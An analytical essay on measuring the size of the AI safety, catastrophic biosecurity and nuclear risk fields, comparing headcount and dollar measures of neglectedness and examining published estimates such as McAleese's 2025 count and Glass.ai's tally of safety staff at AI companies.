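# Counting researchers or counting dollars: how large are the fields of AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk reduction?

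## Why is the size of a field measured at all, and how can people and dollars disagree?

AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk reduction address dangers that could cause worldwide harm. AI safety covers technical research on making artificial intelligence systems safe, along with policy, governance and advocacy about their risks. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The most extreme risk it addresses is global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), the risk of a biological event severe enough to do lasting damage to civilisation worldwide. Nuclear risk reduction is work to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely or less destructive, including arms control, nonproliferation and crisis management.

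Donors and people choosing a career often want to know how large such fields are so they can judge neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives. They treat neglectedness as a sign of how much additional resources would achieve. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, defines neglectedness by the number of "people, or dollars" now going to the problem. Either measure works if both rank problems in the same order, but the rankings can differ.

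The size of a field matters because of a piece of algebra, which *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* sets out. It splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

- importance: benefit gained per percentage point of the problem solved
- tractability: percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources per extra dollar

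Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the benefit per extra dollar. The last factor depends on the field's size, since an extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field that spends $100 million a year but a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion. Using researcher-hours instead of dollars gives the benefit of an extra hour of research.

### Diminishing returns

The algebra favours small fields only if a 1% increase in resources produces about as much progress in a large field as in a small one, so that each extra dollar or hour achieves less as the field grows. The usual argument for this empirical assumption is that people take the best opportunities first. For example, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 money, according to figures in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem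 to focus on*. Large funders have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes open to donors now cost around $3,000 per life.

For research the evidence is more contested. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, calculates that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a newer study of 45 years of patenting by US firms, which found that patents per unit of research input are rising. Part of the disagreement is about units. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant while yields rose from about 100 to about 150 bushels per acre.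 The yearly gain held steady at 1.5 bushels, but as a percentage of yield it fell by a third. There is no agreed unit for catastrophes averted, so neither the chip nor the patent evidence settles how returns behave in the three fields here. The assumption has to rest mostly on the argument about best opportunities.

How fast returns diminish is a further question, and the common answer is logarithmic. If R is the resources invested and k is a constant, the total benefit is

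u(R) = k × ln(R) + constant,

and the value of one more unit is the slope of that curve, k/R. Every doubling of R then yields the same benefit. If one field is ten times as large as another and all else is equal, one more unit there is worth a tenth as much.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford argued that logarithmic returns should be common in fields made up of many separate problems. He assumes that the problems' difficulty ranges fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that difficulty and benefit are not strongly linked, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a field holds ten problems that each take about 1 unit of work, ten that each take about 10 and ten that each take about 100, all equally valuable. The first ten solutions take 10 units in total, the next ten take 100 and the last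 ten take 1,000. Each tenfold rise in effort brings roughly ten more solutions. The pattern also has some empirical support. Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources behind them grow exponentially, as expected under logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt notes that new drug approvals in the United States have behaved in much the same way.

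The logarithmic rule is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whom Cotton-Barratt cites, compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. Under a square-root law, one more unit in a field ten times as large is worth about a third as much, compared with a tenth under the logarithmic law. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress, so the finding is suggestive at most. His own spreadsheet models also depart from the rule. In one, researchers worked in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. As cumulative effort went from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of one more unit fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas the logarithmic rule implies a factor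 of 2. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the rule. 80,000 Hours adds that returns may even increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue.

Sometimes a problem's structure overrides any general curve of returns. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* describes logarithmic returns as essentially a prior for people who know little about the problem, and gives the COVID-19 vaccine as a counterexample. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for getting doses to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

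Which years to count also depends on the problem. For malaria nets, which wear out after about two years, recent spending matters. For a problem that needs solving once, such as inventing a vaccine, 80,000 Hours points out that all the effort ever spent matters. Efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war go back to the 1950s and efforts to reduce AI risk are much more recent, so a count for a single year could show two fields as equal in size when they are at quite different points on their curves.

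### From people to dollars

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for research statistics, defines two units for counting people, headcount and full-time equivalent (FTE). Headcount is the number of people in a field. One FTE is one person working full-time on the subject for a year, so two people who each spend half their time on it are a headcount of two but one FTE.

Cost per FTE is a field's yearly spending divided by its FTEs. It is larger than a salary because it also includes overheads, equipment and computing. Dividing spending by salary therefore overstates the number of researchers, as a calculation in Clancy shows. Economists who study research productivity often divide total research spending by the going wage and call the result the "effective number of researchers". An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers.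 If half the money goes on things other than labour, it employs only 500. Dividing by the full cost per FTE, here $40,000, gives the true figure.

Write D for a field's yearly spending, H for its FTEs and c for its cost per FTE. By definition

D = H × c,

and for two fields A and B

D_A / D_B = (H_A / H_B) × (c_A / c_B).

Whatever the shape of returns, a field's spending is its number of people times its cost per person. If the field with fewer people costs no more per person, it also spends less, so it is the more neglected by both measures. The measures disagree only when the smaller field costs more per person by a factor larger than the one by which the other field outnumbers it.

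An invented example, with figures that describe no actual field:

| | Field A | Field B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Cost per FTE | $400,000 | $150,000 | 2.67 |
| Yearly spending | $400 million | $300 million | 1.33 |

Field B has twice as many staff as field A, so A is more neglected when measured by people. B is more neglected when measured by dollars, because A's cost per full-time equivalent (FTE) is more than twice B's, which puts it above $300,000.

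Both rankings are correct, because one is about adding a researcher and the other about adding money. One more researcher expands A by 0.1% and B by 0.05%. Another million dollars expands A by 0.25% and B by 0.33%, because it pays for two and a half researcher-years in A and nearly seven in B. If returns are logarithmic and the fields are otherwise alike, the extra researcher does twice as much good in A as in B, and the extra million does a third more good in B than in A.

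Published scoring schemes tend to hide this by using a fixed exchange rate between people and dollars. The table that 80,000 Hours uses to score neglectedness equates $100 million with 1,000 full-time staff and $1 billion with 10,000, or $100,000 per person in every row. When the two columns disagree, 80,000 Hours says to use the one that shows the larger resource. For any field that costs more than $100,000 per full-time worker, that is the dollar column, so in practice the scheme measures money. The scale is also too coarse for the cost difference between A and B to matter much, since two points represent a factor of ten and the difference is worth less than one point. 80,000 Hours regards a gap of three points or fewer between two problems' total scores as a close call, so a cost difference of this size can change which field ranks first without making the choice obvious.

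Figures that 80,000 Hours compiled for 2019 come close to a real reversal. They cover only effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Biosecurity received about $41 million and had about 96 highly engaged people; potential risks from AI received about $40 million and had about 430. Biosecurity was therefore between four and five times as neglected by headcount, though the two were about level in funding. The money figures came largely from a grants database and the headcounts from a survey of the movement's members, so many of the people the grants paid may be missing from the headcounts. Dividing money by people, which gives over $400,000 per person in biosecurity, therefore doesn't show what a researcher cost, because the identity holds only when D and H describe the same set of people. The estimate also combined money and people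 by valuing a year of labour at $100,000, a figure its author said could be wrong by a factor of ten. In the discussion below the estimate, he said he mostly prefers to look at the two separately.

### Where a field ends

Every count also depends on how broadly the field is defined. A narrow scope includes only people or money whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. A wide scope adds people and money that bear on the risk but exist for other reasons, such as public health services for biosecurity or the upkeep of weapons stockpiles for nuclear risk. This second group can be far larger than the first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where few researchers work directly on prevention but most of the progress probably comes from general biomedical research.

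Comparing one field counted narrowly with another counted widely therefore measures the difference in scope more than the difference between the fields. In the invented example, counting field B widely might add 18,000 laboratory and hospital staff at the same $150,000 each, bringing B to 20,000 FTEs and $3 billion in spending. A would then look twenty times as neglected as B by people and seven and a half times as neglected by dollars. The two measures would no longer disagree about which field is more neglected, even though no jobs or budgets had changed. Mixing scopes within a single field also distorts the results. Dividing B's wide budget by its narrow staff of 2,000 makes each person appear to cost $1.5 million a year.

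80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, which is close to narrow scope, and accounts for the rest under solvability, its name for tractability. Where outsiders have already done much of the useful work, doubling the direct effort will solve less of what remains, so a lower solvability score should offset the inflated neglectedness score. This is reasonable, but it requires someone to estimate solvability. A simple comparison of field sizes leaves that estimate out, so it doesn't correct for the outside work. Wide counts err in the other direction, because they give a hospital technician the same weight as a specialist in catastrophic pandemics. One could weight each person or dollar by relevance, which 80,000 Hours allows if the same weights are applied to solvability, but it also acknowledges that indirect effort is hard to measure and that its usefulness is even harder to judge.

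## How many people work on AI safety?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed published count, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Other estimates range from 300 in 2022 to a few thousand today, partly because the field has grown, but much of the range comes from differences in whom the estimates count.

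80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that 300 people worked on AI safety. Benjamin Hilton raised the estimate to 400 and explained his reasoning in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023). The organisation now gives a looser and much higher figure in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. The newest count covers only four large AI companies. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, made it for the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who published it in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026).

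| Estimate | Date | Who it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | People reducing existential risk from AI | 300 FTEs |
| McAleese | 2022 | Technical and non-technical AI safety | 400 FTEs |
| Hilton | January 2023 | People working directly on existential risk from AI | 400 FTEs (90% interval 200 to 1,000) |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Technical and non-technical AI safety | About 1,100 FTEs |
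| 80,000 Hours | January 2026 | People working on major AI risks | "A few thousand" |
| Glass.ai | March 2026 | Safety staff at four AI companies | 373 people |

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover.

### The estimates of 300 and 400

80,000 Hours' estimate of 300 people, about two thirds of them in technical research, took three to four hours to produce, according to Hilton. It drew on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. For each organisation on his own list, McAleese used staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and sometimes information from staff to estimate how many people worked on existential risk from advanced AI. He then added independent researchers, which gave about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Readers soon challenged the non-technical figure. One argued for about 55,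 because several organisations on the list had few or no full-time AI safety researchers.

Hilton's revision combines three methods. He began with AI Watch and used its staff lists to estimate how many people at each organisation worked directly on existential risk. He then adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, which counts a share of academic computer science as well as the staff of known organisations, and added a similar share for other disciplines. Finally, he took McAleese's 2022 list and made small changes to its categories. The results differ widely:

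| Starting point | Technical FTEs, mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs, mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

To combine them Hilton used a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical research that gives

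(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312,

and for governance and strategy

(151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107.

The sum is about 420, consistent with his published estimate of 400 people, three quarters of them in technical research. An ordinary average would have been about 460, because it gives more weight to Leech's high figure. That figure makes the most allowance for academic work and is two to three times as high as the other two technical figures. Much of the uncertainty about the field's size in 2022 was therefore about how many academics to include.

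Hilton's estimate of 400 doesn't independently confirm McAleese's identical figure, because Hilton used McAleese's list as one of his three inputs. A reader who checked AI Watch in 2022 could not find the Alignment Research Center, a technical group in California, or the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the larger policy institutes in the field. Hilton warned that the database might lack some organisations, count some people twice and include others who had left.

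His strict inclusion rules left out people still training for safety work, engineers building systems that safety researchers might use but that mainly serve another purpose, and people whose work on other harms from AI helps with existential risk only indirectly. A commenter objected that such rules exclude many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work they include.

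Hilton estimated separately that about 800 people worked in complementary roles. He took the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations where AI Watch had enough data and applied it to the whole field. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. But including these 800 people would triple the count from 400 to 1,200, a far larger change than from 300 to 400.

Hilton spent about two days on the revision and doubted that more work would change anyone's decisions. The logarithmic rule supports that view for the change from 300 to 400. One more researcher is worth 25% less in a field of 400 than in a field of 300, which is a difference of a quarter of a point on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale.

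### McAleese's 2025 count

For his second count, McAleese searched for AI safety organisations on the web and with Google's AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites. He estimated the number of FTEs at each from its team page, LinkedIn, its publications and other output, and the people associated with that output. He describes each final number as an intuitive guess, and many are round numbers such as 5 and 10.

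The technical list has 604 FTEs at organisations that were active in 2025. More than half of these organisations have five FTEs or fewer, so a mistake about any one of them hardly affects the total. Mistakes about the large organisations matter more, because six of them have 210 FTEs between them, about a third of the total. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50 technical FTEs on the list, the AI company Anthropic has 40, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has 31. Google DeepMind and Apart Research have 30 each, and Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, has 29.

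About 120 FTEs work at organisations that McAleese categorises under interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Another 100 work at three organisations that mainly run evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. These divisions are rough because he gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's technical FTEs count as interpretability.

The text of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doesn't quite agree with its tables. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese merged the rows into one of 30 and changed the total in the text to 629, or 604 without three organisations that had closed. The rows add up to 629, but the total printed beneath them is still the old 645. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table has 45 and 489.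 These discrepancies change the overall total by a few per cent at most, far less than the guesswork in individual rows could.

The non-technical figure is less reliable than the technical one. Its largest entries are the European Union's AI Office (50 FTEs), the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge (25) and the AI Security Institute's policy staff (25). A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre pointed out that it studies a broad range of questions about AI and society, and that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs work on the governance of highly advanced AI. He expected the same of other broad institutes on the list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation and might have guessed too high for some.

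### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. For the earlier years, he assumed that each organisation had had the same number of staff since it was founded, so his series includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. His estimate for 2015 is about 50 people. A commenter who was around the field that year thought that at most 30 people worldwide were researching existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his estimate was too high. Overestimating the early figures flattens the curve, so 21% probably understates the long-run growth rate.

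Growth since 2022 is easier to check because McAleese counted technical FTEs in both 2022 and 2025, though from different lists. The count rose from 300 to 604, or 26% a year, but some of that increase must come from the longer list rather than from growth. In the 2025 table, organisations that already existed in 2022 have 386 technical FTEs. Using 386 as the 2022 figure gives growth of 16% a year, which is too low because it ignores any hiring by those organisations after 2022. The true rate is plausibly between the two. Much of the growth comes from new organisations, as about two fifths of the 604 technical FTEs work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including METR, Goodfire and the AI Security Institute.

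McAleese's earlier model forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he counted. The forecast was low mainly because the model started from about 200 researchers in 2022, while McAleese's full count for that year, which included independent researchers, was 300. Starting from 300, the model's 28% annual growth would have given about 630 by 2025, close to the actual count.

McAleese estimates that non-technical work grows by roughly 30% a year, in both organisations and FTEs. He also says that a straight line fits these figures well, but linear growth falls in percentage terms each year, so no single rate describes it. His totals of 100 in 2022 and 500 in 2025 would imply growth of about 70% a year, most of which is unlikely to be real. Organisations that already existed in 2022 have 294 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table, almost three times his 2022 total for the whole non-technical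 field. Some of them have certainly hired people since, but McAleese also seems to count staff more generously now. He put the Leverhulme Centre at four or five people in 2022 and at 25 in 2025.

He also points to growth in the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, an academic search engine, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, and the term covers far more than catastrophic risk, so the increase is better evidence of growing interest in the subject than of a sevenfold rise in the number of specialists.

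AI safety may still be growing more slowly than AI research as a whole. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared McAleese's figure of 21% a year with growth of 30% to 40% a year in the workforce that makes AI systems more capable. The commenter based the higher rate on OpenAI growing from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripling in size, and the number of machine-learning papers published per year roughly doubling every two years. The comparison is loose because company headcounts include sales and legal staff as well as safety researchers, and the 21% is a fifteen-year average that is probably too low. But even the upper estimate for technical safety since 2022, 26% a year, is below the commenter's range.

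### Safety staff at the AI companies

Team pages are a good source for a small non-profit that lists everyone it employs, but a poor one for a large company. Several readers thought McAleese's company figures were too low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 on his technical list. Another was surprised by how few technical safety researchers he gave both DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese said he had used the companies' research agendas and publications to count teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might have missed people, since the companies were growing fast and many of their staff might work on safety only some of the time.

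Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI how many people they employed on safety, but they declined to say. Glass.ai then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full-time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, according to the full column, which Mint reprinted. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about one in thirty worked on safety.

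Glass.ai defined safety broadly. It counted people who work on aligning AI with human values, keeping AI systems secure, or preventing them from worsening users' mental health. It also included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Some of these people would not appear in a count of full-time researchers on catastrophic risk. But a search of public sources also misses anyone whose profile doesn't mention safety, and Olson calls the result a rough approximation.

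OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the numbers were too low, but none gave its own figure. The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, 119, which leaves 254 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic replied that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. xAI didn't respond.

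The companies have an interest in appearing to employ many safety staff, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may work in a product team and not have "safety" in their job title. But if safety is part of everyone's job, few people could be doing it full-time even if the total effort is large. The companies' objections can only be properly assessed with figures for working time, which they haven't published.

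The choice of company figures has a noticeable effect on the total. McAleese's two lists give Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 25, or 105 in all, with nothing for xAI. Replacing these with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total from about 1,100 to about 1,370:

1,104 − 105 + 373 = 1,372.

The companies' share of the field rises from about a tenth in McAleese's count to more than a quarter in Glass.ai's. For Anthropic, Glass.ai's figure is three times McAleese's. Growth can explain only a small part of the gap, since the field would have grown by about a tenth in the six months between the counts. Most of the gap comes from Glass.ai's wider definition and from staff that McAleese missed, but nobody outside the companies can determine how much each contributes. It is safest to treat 1,370 as the sum of a fairly narrow count outside the companies and a wider one inside them.

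### How many people the counts miss

A commenter on McAleese's 2025 count argued that the true number was probably 50% to 100% higher. They pointed out that his 2022 analysis had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 analysis had more than 100 for the same year. The commenter suggested that McAleese notices some people only after they have been in the field for years. If so, the latest count must be missing such people too. An undercount of this size would put the number of technical FTEs at about 900 to 1,200 instead of 604, and the whole field at about 1,650 to 2,200.

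McAleese attributed the upward revisions to including more organisations, which is consistent with the commenter's explanation, and to changing how he reconstructed past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had started with one person and grown steadily to its present size, whereas in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its present size.

The change of method can explain the whole revision of the 2016 figure from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The newer figure comes from the 2025 table, in which the organisations that existed by 2016 have 108 FTEs between them. Under the older assumption, the same organisations would have had only about 34 people in 2016, which is below the original figure. DeepMind would have had 13 instead of 30, and the five groups founded that year, which include OpenAI's safety staff, would have had one person each instead of 52 in total. The revision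 is therefore no reason to think that McAleese had overlooked people, and the estimate of 50% to 100% loses its main support.

There are better reasons to suspect an undercount. An academic who works on technical safety told McAleese that his count covered only people at AI safety organisations. Many university researchers work on the same problems without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. Some people at AI safety organisations do other things, which inflates the count, but the academic expected the omissions to outweigh this. McAleese agreed, and said his count would entirely miss, for example, a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods. Another reader thought the count was missing dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. One suggestion was to look at Chinese research institutes.

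80,000 Hours likewise says that 1,100 may be an undercount because the total includes only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, but doesn't explain how it arrived at this number. The estimate appears in an article about the risk that AI systems will seek power and escape human control, and 80,000 Hours notes that not all of these people focus on that risk.

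For the same reason, the figure doesn't show that the field has grown tenfold since 2022. 80,000 Hours presents it alongside its old estimate of 300, but that estimate counted people working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI under a stricter definition. Hilton had also already raised it to 400 for the same year. McAleese's two technical counts are a better guide to growth, and they suggest that the technical field roughly doubled in three years.

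Both 80,000 Hours and McAleese compare the field with larger efforts. 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, as many people as may work on all major AI risks together. The charity's total includes administrators, but it is unclear whether the AI figure includes support staff. McAleese uses large technical projects, estimating that the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, had about 3,000 researchers and that ITER, an international fusion experiment, has about 2,000 engineers and scientists. These figures are rough because he got them from ChatGPT with web search, but he concludes that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A commenter replied that having too few people on AI safety would be much worse than having too many.

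Whether the field has 1,100 people or a few thousand matters more for its neglectedness than the difference between Hilton's estimate and the previous one. If the true number is 3,000, then assuming logarithmic returns, one more researcher would add a little over a third as much as in a field of 1,100. That would lower the neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by just under one point, enough to reverse the order of two fields of similar size.

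## How many people work on catastrophic biological risk and on nuclear risk?

Chris Bakerlee of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, estimates that about 160 people work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, a post about a new training programme, cites his figure. No comparable headcount seems to exist for nuclear risk reduction. The nearest substitutes are a survey, a set of interviews and a directory of projects, none of which was designed to count the people in the field.

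Far more people do work related to these risks than work directly on reducing them, so it helps to divide each field into three groups. The first is people whose stated job is to reduce the catastrophic risk. The second is the wider policy field, which is health security for biology, and arms control and nonproliferation for nuclear weapons. The third is public employees who would count only under a broad definition, such as epidemiologists and the engineers who maintain warheads.

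### Full-time work on the worst biological risks

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Bakerlee's team, gave a lower figure in August 2025. He told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on strategies that would cover the worst-case scenarios, by which he meant catastrophes that could threaten human survival.

The difference between under 100 and 160 is more likely to come from different definitions than from growth, because an increase that large within about a year would be much faster than any growth rate McAleese found in AI safety. Snyder-Beattie's wording covers only people working on strategies for the very worst cases. Bakerlee included people at any organisation squarely focused on existential biological risk, even if they personally cared more about the other benefits of their work. He left out people for whom biosecurity is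 only part of the job, and people whose work helps reduce the risk without directly aiming to.

Both figures are rough, and neither came with a list of organisations, so outsiders can't check them row by row as readers did with McAleese's tables. Both also come from the same team and appeared alongside appeals for recruits, which are more persuasive when the number is very small. Still, people whose job is to fund this work are well placed to know who does it.

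Bakerlee's rule is stricter than McAleese's in one respect, because it counts only full-time staff, while a count of FTEs includes part-time work. The figure of 160 is therefore closer to a minimum for the field's FTEs than to a central estimate.

Some parts of the field are tiny. The fellowship's organisers think that fewer than 30 people may be working on defence-in-depth, a set of protections meant to work against any pathogen: protective equipment, safer indoor air, detection of unknown pathogens, and rapid development of vaccines and drugs. About ten people work full-time on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The fellowship plans a first cohort of at least 20, which would enlarge the defence-in-depth group by two thirds or more if all of them stayed in that work. Returns may still be increasing in groups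 this small, so the logarithmic rule is a poor guide to the value of one more person.

Whether the field has 100 or 160 people matters for Snyder-Beattie's argument for working on biology rather than AI. He puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%, while some people put the chance of extinction from AI at 30%, which is 10 to 30 times as large. He argued that biology's neglectedness and tractability could still outweigh that difference. If AI safety has 1,100 people and returns are logarithmic, one more person adds 11 times as much in a field of 100 as in AI safety, just enough to offset a tenfold difference in risk. In a field of 160, one more person adds only about 7 times as much, so biology would also have to be about one and a half times as tractable to offset a tenfold difference, and more than four times as tractable to offset a thirtyfold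 one.

### Lists of biosecurity organisations

McAleese built his count of the AI safety field from a list of organisations, and similar lists exist for biosecurity. *Map of the biosecurity landscape* (Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most complete. Görlitz and colleagues described an earlier version as a list of organisations relevant to global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). By December 2023, according to its introduction, the list had expanded from organisations working explicitly on GCBRs to a wider range of biosecurity work.

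The headings in the section on think tanks show how far it expanded:

| Region | Heading | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Explicitly focused on catastrophic or existential risks from pandemics | 7 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Europe | General pandemic preparedness or biological weapons | 2 | Independent Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat |
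| United States | Explicitly focused on biosecurity | 16 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) |
| United States | Traditional think tanks with some relevant work | 5 | Carnegie Endowment, Council on Foreign Relations |

Only 7 of the 30 entries are under a heading that mentions catastrophic risk, and some of those seven don't focus mainly on biological risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, for example, studies existential risks of every kind, so counting its whole staff as biosecurity specialists would overstate how many people work on catastrophic biological risk. The American headings don't separate catastrophic risk from the rest of biosecurity. One of the 16 entries is a technology policy centre at Georgetown University that the compilers describe as generally more focused on AI.

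The compilers also list an alliance against drug-resistant infections and note that it doesn't focus on GCBRs. Gregory Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, uses drug resistance as his example of a global disaster that isn't a GCBR. He cites a worst-case model in which it kills 100 million people over 35 years, but he doesn't think drug resistance could threaten humanity's future, since people lived without antibiotics for most of history.

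The list is too broad in these places, but it also leaves out most of the laboratories. Görlitz and colleagues say that universities do most of the relevant technical work and companies do a smaller part, yet their section on academic laboratories has only one entry, a group at the University of Birmingham. They advise newcomers who want to do technical work to consider traditional research careers. A count based on organisations with a catastrophic-risk mission would probably miss anyone who followed that advice.

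Biosecurity researchers are hard to find because few of them use the label. BlueDot Impact's *Database of potential technical biosecurity PhD advisors* drew on pandemic research institutes, grant programmes and the co-authors of relevant papers. Its compilers only occasionally saw biosecurity mentioned explicitly, and they struggled to find consistent criteria for which laboratories were relevant enough. They generally included a laboratory only if it had already published directly on a relevant topic. A biosecurity headcount would therefore probably miss academics, as McAleese's AI safety count does.

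Even a list with catastrophic risk in its title can include organisations with broader purposes. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) carried news from 16 organisations described there as working to reduce global catastrophic biological risks. Some clearly fit that description, such as SecureBio, which develops ways to detect and defend against catastrophic pandemics. But the list also includes the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic and pandemic threats of many sizes, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

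A newer database, biosecurity.world, covers both the broad field and the narrow one, since users can filter for the organisations most concerned with global catastrophic biological risks. According to *Announcing biosecurity.world*, it listed about 120 organisations at launch and was heavily biased towards the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain and the rest of Europe. Researchers from the École normale supérieure in France and Oxford University review proposed additions, and the project records its decisions so that others can challenge them.

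The database is a good starting point for a headcount, but the number of organisations can't replace one, because a government agency and a three-person charity each occupy one row. Bakerlee's comparison of his count of 160 people in biosecurity with a figure of more than 200 AI safety organisations has the same weakness. It suggests that biosecurity is small but doesn't give the ratio between the two workforces.

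### Health security and public health

Adding up team pages would work best for organisations with a single purpose, such as SecureBio and Blueprint Biosecurity. Blueprint Biosecurity works on protective equipment, germicidal light and other ways to stop diseases spreading indoors. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which develops standards and tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA, is a harder case because screening also guards against smaller attacks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is harder still because its stated aim, to strengthen health security and save lives, covers far more than catastrophes.

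Even a stated focus on catastrophic risk may not settle who belongs in the inner ring. NTI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* presents reducing GCBRs as the purpose of an entire programme. Some of the work, such as research on preventing powerful states and terrorists from using biological weapons, aims directly at the worst cases. The programme also includes an index of how well 195 countries are prepared for outbreaks, which covers GCBRs among other things. Counting by stated purpose would put everyone who works on the index in the inner ring, but Bakerlee's rule would leave out anyone whose work on it is useful against catastrophes without aiming at them directly.

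The boundary also depends on how a GCBR is defined. Lewis suggests the death of 10% of the human population as a rough threshold for a threat to civilisation. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* adopts a definition used by scholars at the Johns Hopkins centre, which sets no death toll and covers sudden, extraordinary and widespread disasters beyond the collective power of governments and the private sector to control. A pandemic that killed 3% of humanity and overwhelmed every government would meet the Johns Hopkins definition but fall below Lewis's threshold. Specialists preparing for such a pandemic would therefore be counted in the inner or the middle ring depending on the definition used.

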